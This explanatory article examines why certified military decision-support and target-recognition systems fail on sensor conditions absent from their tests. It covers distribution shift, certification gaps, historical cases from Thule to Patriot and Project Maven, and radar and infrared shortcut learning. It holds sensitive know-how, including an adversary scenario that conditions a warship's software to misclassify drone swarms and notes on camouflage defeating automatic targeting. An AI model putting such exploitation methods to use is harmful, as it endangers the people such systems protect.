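# Out-of-distribution failure in certified military decision-support systems: why test scenarios miss real sensor conditions

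## What are certified military decision-support systems, and what does out-of-distribution mean?

A military decision-support system is software that processes data, usually from sensors, and gives people identifications, warnings or recommendations, but leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces use these systems to sort surveillance images, warn air-defence crews of incoming missiles and propose targets. Before a system enters service, testers run it against a set of scenarios and recorded data, and one or more authorities formally find that it meets stated requirements. Any such finding is a certification in the broad sense.

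An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from the data used to train or test the system in a way that can affect the output. Snow, a steeper viewing angle, a camouflage net or a jammer can each make a radar image OOD. A system can therefore pass every test and still fail in service on kinds of input that nobody tested. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force, says deployed models are certain to meet operational conditions absent from their training data and to behave in ways nobody anticipated.

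### From radar echo to decision

A military decision-support system might, for example, classify vehicles in radar images for a targeting cell, the staff section that finds and vets targets for a commander. An aircraft carries a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms an image by combining the echoes it collects along the flight path. A signal processor corrects those echoes for the aircraft's motion and turns them into a grid of brightness values. Detection software picks out bright clusters that might be vehicles and cuts a small patch around each. A recognition model then gives the patch a score for each class it was trained to recognise, such as tank, armoured personnel carrier or lorry. Engineers call this stage automatic target recognition (ATR). Fusion software puts the highest-scoring label on a map, next to drone video and radio intercepts from the same area. Another program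 then ranks the marked vehicles and recommends some for attack or a closer look, and an officer reads the list and decides what to do.

Much of the original signal never reaches the officer, who sees a map symbol and "tank, 94 per cent" but perhaps never the patch of grey speckle they are based on. If snow has altered that patch, the map symbol looks the same, and the officer may even take a radio intercept from a nearby farm as confirmation.

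Air and missile defence has a similar chain. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, models it as sensing, communicating, engaging and then checking whether the interceptor hit. Sensing consists of detecting, tracking and identifying an object, in that order. The project lists mistaking a friendly object for a threat among the hazards of sensing, and attributes it to faulty AI programming, human-machine interaction and deliberate attack. An identification error becomes an input to every later stage.

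### Where decision support ends and autonomous weapons begin

The vehicle tool doesn't fire anything, so it falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. States have not agreed on an international definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, has its own. Under the DoD definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once activated, even if an operator is supervising and could override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, according to the wording in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

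This distinction affects which testing rules legally apply. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that contains these definitions, requires realistic testing against adversaries who take countermeasures, but it applies only to weapon systems. It therefore covers a recognition model inside a missile seeker but not the same model on a targeting cell's laptop, although other test rules may still cover the latter.

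Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two kinds of system by how errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it immediately, whereas a decision-support system's misidentification does harm only if people act on it. Blanchard and Bruun also find that decision support is used in several phases of targeting, from drawing up target lists to carrying out the mission, while autonomous weapons are used only in the mission phase. Within decision support, *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) distinguishes tools that process intelligence from tools that nominate targets. The vehicle tool processes intelligence when it labels patches and nominates targets when it ranks those patches, using the same model for both.

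Blanchard and Bruun acknowledge that the boundary can blur in practice, because a person who relies too heavily on the software may become a passive approver of its recommendations. In *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or commands one. They were responding to a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, which gave DoD 90 days to update the directive. The US military had already revised its targeting principles in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

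Human review helps with out-of-distribution failure only to the extent that the reviewer has information the model lacks. If the model labels a lorry as a tank, an officer may catch the error by looking at drone video of the same field, but cannot catch it from the label alone.

### What "certified" covers

A system like the vehicle tool needs several separate approvals rather than a single certificate. An airworthiness authority checks that the aircraft is still safe to fly with the radar on board. Safety engineers examine whether the equipment could injure its users, and a network authority decides whether the software may connect to military systems. None of these approvals requires testing whether the model can tell a tank from a lorry in snow.

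The National Academies describe two kinds of testing that the US Air Force has traditionally kept separate. Developmental testing takes place while a system is being designed and built, and checks it against technical specifications and the contract. Operational testing has representative users operate the system under conditions as close as possible to combat, and measures whether they can accomplish a mission with it. A system that passes operational testing is cleared for fielding, while one that fails returns to developmental testing. The Air Force later declares initial operating capability, once an ordinary unit can use the system effectively, and then full operational capability, sometimes years afterwards.

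An operational test report is thus evidence about particular trials, with particular crews, in the weather at the range at the time. Fielding the system is a separate decision, and the official who makes it also weighs other factors. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a recent example from outside decision support, a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems. The memorandum treats permission to operate on networks, access to radio spectrum, weapons safety review and legal review as separate hurdles. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and it allows interim approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk.

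Approvals are also limited in scope. Under the Department of Defense (DoD) directive, most new autonomous weapons need the consent of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or intended operational environment put it outside the original approval. A separate document, DoD Manual 5000.101, covers the operational testing of AI-enabled systems more broadly.

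An AI model is sometimes added to a military system after that system has been certified. The National Academies found in 2023 that the Department of the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for integrating and testing AI. The few examples the committee knew of were capabilities the service had added to major systems already in the field, outside the normal acquisition route. One was Project Maven, a military programme best known for recognising objects in imagery. In such cases, the host system's test report covers a version without the model. CSIS reports that the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formal program of record in March 2026.

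### Distributions, and three ways they change

Developers of a recognition model divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use the training data to set the model's internal parameters and the validation data to choose between versions and settings. They hold back the test data until the end, to estimate how well the finished model will do on new examples. Usage varies, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes one held-back set that serves for both tuning and final evaluation. That practice tends to overstate the model's performance, because the developers have already adjusted the model to the examples they use to evaluate it.

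A distribution is the range of inputs a system receives and how often each kind occurs. If the developers of the vehicle tool split their patches at random, patches from the same flights over the same fields end up in all three sets. The test score then estimates performance on more patches from those flights. It applies to operations only if operational data come from the same distribution, a condition Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption.

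The symbol x stands for an image patch, and y for the true class of the vehicle in it. P(x) is how often each kind of patch appears, P(y) is how often each vehicle class appears, and P(y|x) is the probability of each class given the patch.

In covariate shift the inputs change while their meaning stays the same:

P_test(x) ≠ P_operation(x), with P(y|x) unchanged.

The tool's developers collected training patches in summer, but the targeting cell uses the tool in winter. Snow doesn't change whether a patch shows a tank, so an ideal classifier would lose no accuracy. The real model only approximates P(y|x), and training pushes that approximation to be accurate only for inputs like those that are plentiful in the training data. Winter patches are not, so training never required the model to classify them well. Changes in viewing angle can cause the same problem, and one was enough to make an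 experimental Air Force target-recognition algorithm fail.

A new sensor can also change P(y|x), which the definition assumes stays fixed. The model receives a grid of numbers, and P(y|x) describes which vehicles could have produced that grid with that radar. If a patch contains a bright shape 20 pixels long and each pixel covers 0.3 metres, the object is 6 metres long, about right for a personnel carrier. If a new radar records 0.5 metres per pixel, the same grid shows an object 10 metres long, perhaps a missile launcher. Rescaling the images would correct this case, but it would not restore detail that a coarser radar never recorded. When two vehicles produce the same image at the coarser resolution, P(y|x) has changed and even a perfect classifier can only guess between them.

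An adversary can do something similar without touching the equipment. In a hypothetical scenario from Cruz and colleagues, an enemy repeatedly sends small swarms of harmless surveillance drones past a warship until its software learns to class them as non-hostile, then sends an armed swarm that looks like them. The inputs stay the same but the correct label changes, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift.

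Label shift is a change in the mix of classes, P(y), while the appearance of each class stays the same. Its effects are easy to underrate because overall accuracy may not change. Suppose the tool recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 5 per cent of lorries for tanks. On a test set of 500 tanks and 500 lorries, it reports 500 tanks, of which 475 are real. In a district with 20 tanks and 1,980 lorries, it reports 118 tanks, of which 99 are lorries. It still classifies 95 per cent of all vehicles correctly, but only 16 per cent of the tank reports the officer acts on are true.

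A new class is a worse problem than a change in the mix of known classes. The final stage of a recognition model usually divides a total score of one among the classes on its list, so the model must label an unlisted type of launcher as a tank, a carrier or a lorry, possibly with a high score. Hodge and colleagues classify this case as label shift, but it should be treated separately because the remedies differ. Developers who know the new mix of tanks and lorries can correct the scores arithmetically, but reweighting cannot produce a label that the model does not have.

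### Operating conditions and the operational design domain

An operating condition is a property of the sensor, the target or the environment that changes the data. For the vehicle tool, sensor conditions include resolution, noise and depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar views the ground. Target conditions include turret position, open hatches, netting and battle damage. Environmental conditions include snow, wet soil, a nearby tree line and jamming. Some conditions change slowly. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) mentions dirt that builds up on sensors and landscapes that change over time, and adds that even a sensor software update can shift the data.

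The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system's developers intend it to work. Military texts often use the terms "operational envelope" or "performance envelope" instead. Hodge and colleagues say that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside the ODD.

Suppose the vehicle tool's ODD allows depression angles from 15 to 45 degrees, over temperate terrain, at any time of year. A crew that images a road at 60 degrees is outside the ODD. The aircraft's navigation data include the angle, so a simple check could raise a warning, and the crew can be held to a written limit.

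Suppose the crew images the same road at 30 degrees in January, and every test flight took place between May and September. The crew is still within the ODD, because "any time of year" includes snow. But no test included snow, and nothing in the written limits would lead the crew to suspect a problem. The National Academies give a similar example, in which a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in such weather.

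Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear too few times in the training images for the model to learn it. They also describe a different fault, in which the data were adequate but the model failed to learn a particular sign because of how its developers set up the training.

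The diagram covers what the model has learned, but the test suite also has gaps. If the vehicle tool's training data lacked snow but the test data included it, the score would drop and the developers would discover the problem before fielding the tool. If the training data included snow but the test data did not, the tool might work well in snow, but the test would not show whether it did. The dangerous case is when both sets lack snow, which is likely if developers draw them from a single summer's collection.

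## What has gone wrong when fielded systems met conditions their tests lacked?

The best-documented failures of this kind happened in missile warning and air defence between 1960 and 2003. Those systems used rules written by engineers, not machine learning, and the rules gave wrong results in conditions the engineers had overlooked or handled badly. Evidence about machine-learning systems is newer and much thinner. It consists of remarks by officials, a few figures in the press and some short planning experiments.

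### The moon over Thule, 1960

The US Air Force built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of three radar sites, to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The 1957 requirement was for radars that would work in all weather and reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, according to Ray's declassified official history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. The first site, at Thule in Greenland, had four fixed detection radars. Each sent out two flat fans of radio energy, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees, and a computer used the echoes to estimate an object's trajectory and where it would land.

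The plans also included tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms. The Air Force postponed them to save money, so Thule had none when it reached initial operating capability around October 1, 1960. Equipment checks were still under way, and the Air Force did not declare the site fit even for manual operation until December 31. Thule is therefore an example of a system in early use, before it had passed all its tests.

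On October 5 the moon rose through the radars' fan-shaped beams. A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. That delay is at most about 0.03 seconds for an object within the radars' range of 2,500 nautical miles, but about two and a half seconds for the moon. By the time the moon's echo returns, the radar has sent later pulses, and the receiver can match the echo to one of those, which makes a very distant object look close.

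At the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the display went to alarm level five, the highest level at the time. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the stated certainty of an attack was 99.9 per cent. But Ray writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no points of impact. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, give the same account and add that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, also dismissed the alarm.

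Other versions are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" spreading over the continent. In Radomes' *BMEWS*, a former Thule technician recalls thousands of warnings overwhelming the computer while NORAD staff kept the doors of Cheyenne Mountain locked for several hours. The detail about the doors is probably wrong, since Ray places NORAD's operations centre at that time in a building at Ent Air Force Base. The calmer version is better supported, although official historians may have had their own reasons to prefer it.

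Engineers soon found a remedy. According to the technician, they made the receivers change frequency every second and a half whenever the moon was due to rise, so that its echoes came back on a frequency the receivers had already left. Test equipment on the site and vehicles driving near the antennas then set off more false alarms. Satellites and their fragments later caused others, which required another modification in July 1961. The 1957 requirement listed some natural causes of false alarms, but the Air Force discovered the other causes by running the radars.

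### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

The Soviet Union's first early-warning satellites, called Oko, had to detect only land-based missiles launched from US territory, a narrower task than their American counterparts had. They watched the edge of the Earth, where a burning rocket motor would stand out against black space. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that this view also made false alarms less likely, because light reflected from clouds or snow had to pass through a great deal of atmosphere to reach the satellite. The Soviet military put the system on combat duty in 1982, although its spacecraft and software still had faults.

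The early-warning system's designers knew that sunlight could be a problem. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that several satellites watched the same area at once, which made it less likely that direct sunlight or reflections off clouds would blind them all. This overlap mainly protected against missing a real launch and did less to stop a single satellite from reporting a launch that had not happened.

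Shortly after midnight Moscow time on September 26, 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the sensor. Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service. The software reported five missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the control centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He later said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure, according to the Sun Journal.

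Petrov doubted the alarm because it didn't fit his idea of how a real attack would look, though he had no better view of Montana than the software did. Forden points out that this reasoning would have offered no protection if the reflections had produced hundreds of apparent launches.

A military panel investigated the incident, which Soviet authorities kept secret. Podvig says investigators later attributed the alarm to software that could not properly handle reflected sunlight. The Soviet Union began placing operational warning satellites in a second type of orbit in 1984, apparently so that at least one would always have a view free of glare. Published accounts don't describe the acceptance tests, so it is unclear whether testers left out reflected sunlight or included it only at less troublesome angles.

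### The clock error at Dhahran, 1991

The US Army designed its Patriot air-defence system to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 over Europe. It expected crews to move often to avoid detection and to run the system for only a few hours in one place. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used Patriot against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which flew at about Mach 5, and generally kept the batteries in fixed positions. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry by the audit office of the US Congress, describes what happened next.

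On February 25, 1991, the Patriot battery protecting Dhahran Air Base in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached. The battery did not engage it, and the missile hit an Army barracks, killing 28 Americans.

After a Patriot radar first detects an object, software predicts where the object will be next and processes only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object turns up there, the software confirms it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the object's speed and on the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the software had to convert into seconds by multiplying by 0.1. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095, so the error grew with every tick:

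clock error in seconds ≈ 0.000000095 × tenths of a second since start-up.

In 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million tenths, which gives an error of about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

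These distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second). At that lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. That is still about twice the depth of the gate, which was about 275 metres, judging by GAO's statement that the shift after eight hours was 20 per cent of it. Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent of the gate's depth, after about 20 hours.

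The Army had evidence of the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders declined to do for fear of causing a shutdown. On February 11 the Patriot project office received the Israeli figure for the error after eight hours of operation. Officials released corrected software on February 16, but it did not reach Dhahran until February 26, the day after the attack. In the meantime, crews could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds. But officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for as long as eight hours, and they did not work out when the error would become disabling. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant.

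The untested condition was how long the system had been running, not anything unusual about the Scud or its radar echo. The designers expected crews to run it for only a "few hours" at a time, but no one had told the crews to observe that limit. The error grew linearly with running time, so a single endurance test of about a day with a simulated Scud would probably have exposed it. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

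### Friendly aircraft over Iraq, 2003

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, the task for which the Army had since adapted it. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight successes and one probable success. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and operators learned to trust the software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack.

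The heavy attack never came, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile engagement. This resembles the label shift in the example of the 20 tanks and 1,980 lorries. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could be expected at some point.

On the night of March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that the Patriot missile system's software identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and by their failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, an electronic query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically.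 The profile covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and was broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land.

The Tornado did not answer the query, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could send only the encrypted form of the query because it lacked the codes for the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had to contact headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio.

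The Patriot crew's display identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the aircraft. The sequence from classification to impact took three minutes, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. The inquiry also thought that the programmers should have based the missile profile on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

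Another Patriot battery shot down an American fighter, killing its pilot. In a third incident, Fox News reported, an American pilot bombed a Patriot radar after the system mistakenly tracked the aircraft. One possible explanation for the loss of the American fighter is that several Patriot radars operating close together produced a false missile track. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention this explanation, and the board's full report is classified.

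The Board noted that the encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The services already knew about this fault, so more testing would not have helped. Better examples of untested conditions are the overly broad missile profile and the use of procedures meant for heavy missile attacks when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

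### Recognition software: an Air Force test and Project Maven

The most quoted case involving a learned system is a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. An experimental target-recognition program had done well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent" and blamed the training data.

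Defense One reported his remarks under the headline *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90 per cent was the program's confidence score for its answers, not their measured accuracy. In the same test, about three quarters of the answers were wrong. An analyst who took the confidence score at face value would have expected one error in ten.

The test does not prove that a new viewing angle alone can defeat a recognition model, though people often cite it as proof. The sensor and the number of missiles also changed, and Simpson did not say how much each change contributed. Controlled radar experiments are better evidence because they can vary one condition at a time. The program was also experimental, and testers found its fault before any targeting cell relied on it.

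Project Maven's image-recognition software was already in use when Bloomberg reported Pentagon data on its accuracy in 2024. The software correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times repeated these figures in 2026, but they should not be read as the system's present accuracy, because vision models have improved a great deal since 2024 and the Maven Smart System has grown into a much larger platform.

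The accuracy figures are hard to interpret even for 2024. An accuracy of 60 per cent could mean that the software missed many objects, mislabelled them, or both, and these are very different faults for an officer reading a target list. The published comparison also lacks a figure for human analysts in bad weather. If their accuracy fell just as steeply, cloud and haze had probably removed the detail needed to identify a vehicle, and training on more bad-weather images could do little to help. If the analysts' accuracy barely fell, the detail was still in the images and the model had not learned to use it, which would be an ordinary out-of-distribution failure.

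Camouflage causes similar trouble in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets there because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective against uncamouflaged targets in large offensives. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but he has a commercial reason to give a higher number.

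### Attack plans that overlooked the weather

Recommendation software can fail in this way even if it doesn't process images. In the summer of 2025 the US Air Force held DASH-2, the second in a series of short experiments with AI tools for battle managers. Six industry teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software that matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Crews using the software then competed against crews without it.

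The AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff needed about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the tools produced plans roughly 400 times as fast. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who took part in the programme, gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. Cloud can block the infrared light the sensor needs.

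This differs from what happened to the recognition program in 2021. General Claude said the software "didn't factor in" the weather, which suggests that the developers had left it out, not that a model had met unfamiliar data. The result for the user is much the same, because the recommendation looks plausible but is wrong in one kind of weather. A battle manager could catch the mistake, but only by knowing both the forecast and the weapon's sensor and by taking the time to check, which is difficult when ten plans arrive every eight seconds.

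General Claude blamed the two-week schedule and said that a tool for real use would take longer to build. He did not say how many of the plans were unworkable, so there is no error rate for DASH-2. The Air Force had reported better results from DASH-1 earlier that year, saying AI made planning about seven times faster without adding mistakes. The experiments had different tasks and used different, hurriedly built tools, so a difference in their results need not reflect a change in the underlying technology. DASH-3 was under way by September 2025, with many of the DASH-2 companies taking part.

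### Similar outcomes with other causes

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials. The US military was using Maven to help select targets, and members of Congress asked whether AI had picked the school.

Later reporting points to old data. The building stood beside a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the imagery they used was seven years old. Former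 military officials also blamed people who supplied stale data, not the AI.

On this account, the strike was planned from the old database entry, and no sensor met an unfamiliar condition. Even a recognition model that worked perfectly in any weather would not have corrected that entry, but linking the databases might have. Some targeting experts want to use more AI for this purpose, for example to compare target lists automatically with public maps and refer any discrepancy to a person.

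Two American nuclear alarms also belong in a separate category, because the sensors worked correctly and the weather was irrelevant. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a realistic training tape into the computer that ran the warning programs, and command posts saw what looked like a massive Soviet strike. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made the displays show random numbers of incoming missiles. Forden describes how officers dismissed both alarms after checking the original satellite and radar data, which showed no attack.

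The Norwegian rocket of January 1995 is harder to classify. Scientists studying the northern lights launched the largest sounding rocket ever to leave the island of Andøya, and to Russian radar technicians its flight resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. The radar had detected a real rocket, but a harmless object looked like a dangerous one, as with the unlisted launcher that a recognition model must label a tank, a carrier or a lorry. Here, though, people interpreted the radar data. President Boris Yeltsin activated the case linking him to military advisers, and Forden is fairly confident that its display, which drew on Russia's warning satellites, showed no attack.

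### What remains classified

Most military test results are secret, and published accounts of these failures do not include the original test plans, so the claim that testers left out a particular condition is usually an inference. The inference is strongest for Patriot in 1991, because Army officials told GAO that they had not expected such long running times. For Thule, it rests on the written requirement and the repairs that followed. For the Soviet satellites, it rests on little more than the timing of the first known alarm. The public evidence on Patriot in 2003 includes a detailed summary of the British inquiry but only a few pages from the Defense Science Board.

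The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. They became public because people died, because a government declassified an old history or because a general chose to speak at a conference. If an analyst notices that Maven has mislabelled a lorry in fog and corrects it, the mistake is unlikely to appear in any published report. Armed forces also do not usually publish how often a system has worked in weather it was not tested in. Outsiders therefore know neither the number of failures nor the number of uses, and cannot calculate how often fielded systems fail in untested conditions.

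## Why does recognition fail when the sensor's conditions change?

A recognition model learns to separate the classes in its training images using any differences those images contain. Some differences come from the vehicles themselves, and others come from the viewing angle, the ground or the weather when the images were taken. A model that relies on the second kind makes errors when those conditions change. The clearest public evidence comes from radar, because radar researchers have large sets of images with the conditions recorded for each one.

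### One vehicle, many radar images

Unlike a photograph, which shows a vehicle's outline, a radar image shows mostly a few bright points and a dark shadow. The points appear where flat surfaces and corners send the pulse straight back to the antenna, and the shadow falls on the far side, where the vehicle blocks the beam. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a fairly small change in depression angle or azimuth (the direction from which the radar images the vehicle) can alter which points dominate. Images of a single vehicle type then vary more, and different types become harder to tell apart.

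Simple geometry shows how much the depression angle matters. On flat ground, a vehicle of height h casts a radar shadow of length h / tan θ, where θ is the depression angle. Radar also places each echo by its distance from the antenna, and a roof is closer to an aircraft than the ground beneath it. The image therefore shows the roof too near the radar, by about h × tan θ, which engineers call layover. For a vehicle 2.5 metres tall:

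| Depression angle | Shadow length (metres) | Shift of the roof (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| 30° | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 45° | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 60° | 1.4 | 4.3 |

In a radar image taken at a depression angle of 15°, a tank's shadow is usually longer than the tank. At 60° the shadow has almost disappeared, and the roof appears several metres away from the tracks.

The crew can also change the image by turning the turret, opening a hatch or strapping fuel drums to the hull, which moves the corners that produce the bright points. The surroundings can change it too, and radar engineers call their echoes clutter. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared images of one sport-utility vehicle on bare soil, at a factory and in woodland. At the factory, buildings and roadside trees could put the vehicle in radar shadow and weaken its echoes. In the woodland, echoes from the trees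 overlapped with the vehicle's.

### Snow, haze and nightfall

In visible-light images, haze lowers contrast and blurs the edges of distant objects. Snow can make a green vehicle on brown earth look dark against a white background, or white if the vehicle has stood there overnight.

Infrared cameras work in the dark because they record heat, but their images depend on the weather and engine use over the preceding hours. *YOLOatr* (2025), a paper on infrared target recognition for defence, lists weather, time of day, sensor calibration and viewpoint as sources of variation. Contrast can even reverse between day and night. According to *ThermalDiffusion* (2025), water looks cooler than the surrounding land by day and warmer after sunset because it loses heat more slowly.

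Software can imitate bad weather by altering clear images. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), one version of an infrared detector scored 77.6 on the original images, 33.9 with simulated frost and 7.9 with simulated snow. None of the five versions in the same comparison scored above 15 with simulated snow. These scores may be poor predictors of performance in a real winter, because real snow also changes the temperature of the ground, which a thermal camera records.

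In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a vehicle detector on real infrared images. The training images came from three drone datasets, and most were taken from 80 to 120 metres up. They scored the detector by mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises missed vehicles, false detections and badly placed boxes. It scored 63.3 on held-back images from the same datasets and 50.8 on an unfamiliar dataset with a similar viewpoint. On another unfamiliar dataset, filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up, it scored 25.6.

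Part of that last fall occurred because the low-altitude images are harder in themselves. When the researchers added real training images from that dataset, the score rose only to 52.3, so unfamiliar conditions account for about 27 of the 38 points lost. The datasets differed in scene and camera as well as altitude, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of any one condition. It also did not test weather.

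### Training rewards any cue that works

For each training image, a classifier gives the correct class some probability p. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a penalty, usually

loss = −log p.

The penalty depends only on p, not on which part of the image produced it. Suppose that, on the day of the collection flight, the tanks stood on coarse grass and the lorries on gravel. A model that tells grass from gravel reduces the penalty just as well as one that recognises a turret. If ground texture is easier to extract, the model will probably learn it first. Further training then does little to teach it the turret, because training pushes up the correct class's score with a strength proportional to 1 − p. At p = 0.99 that strength is a fiftieth of its value at p = 0.5.

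A cue of this kind is a shortcut, meaning that it separates the classes in the training data but is not the property the system should recognise. Geirhos and colleagues described the general pattern in 2020, and *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) applied it to radar. Test images from the same flight as the training images contain the same grass and gravel, so a system that relies on the shortcut also scores well on the test.

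### MSTAR and the 99 per cent score

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar recognition mainly on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of images of ten military vehicles. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency released it in the 1990s. More than half of the studies in the field still rely on it, according to Liu and colleagues.

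Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, set out the variations that algorithms in the programme behind the dataset would have to handle, including a range of depression angles, moving parts such as turrets, different equipment on the same vehicle, partial concealment and differences between vehicles of one type. They also warned that matching images against measured examples works only in the situations those examples cover. The programme favoured software that calculates how a target should look under current conditions.

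Most later researchers trained their models on the measured images instead, and the public images offer little variety. Most were taken at one grassy location and at depression angles of 15° and 17°, and some vehicles have no images at other angles. The usual test became the "standard operating condition", in which researchers train a model on images taken at 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. This change lengthens the shadow of a vehicle 2.5 metres tall by about a metre. Deep networks now score about 99 per cent on this test. Tests with larger changes kept the name "extended operating conditions".

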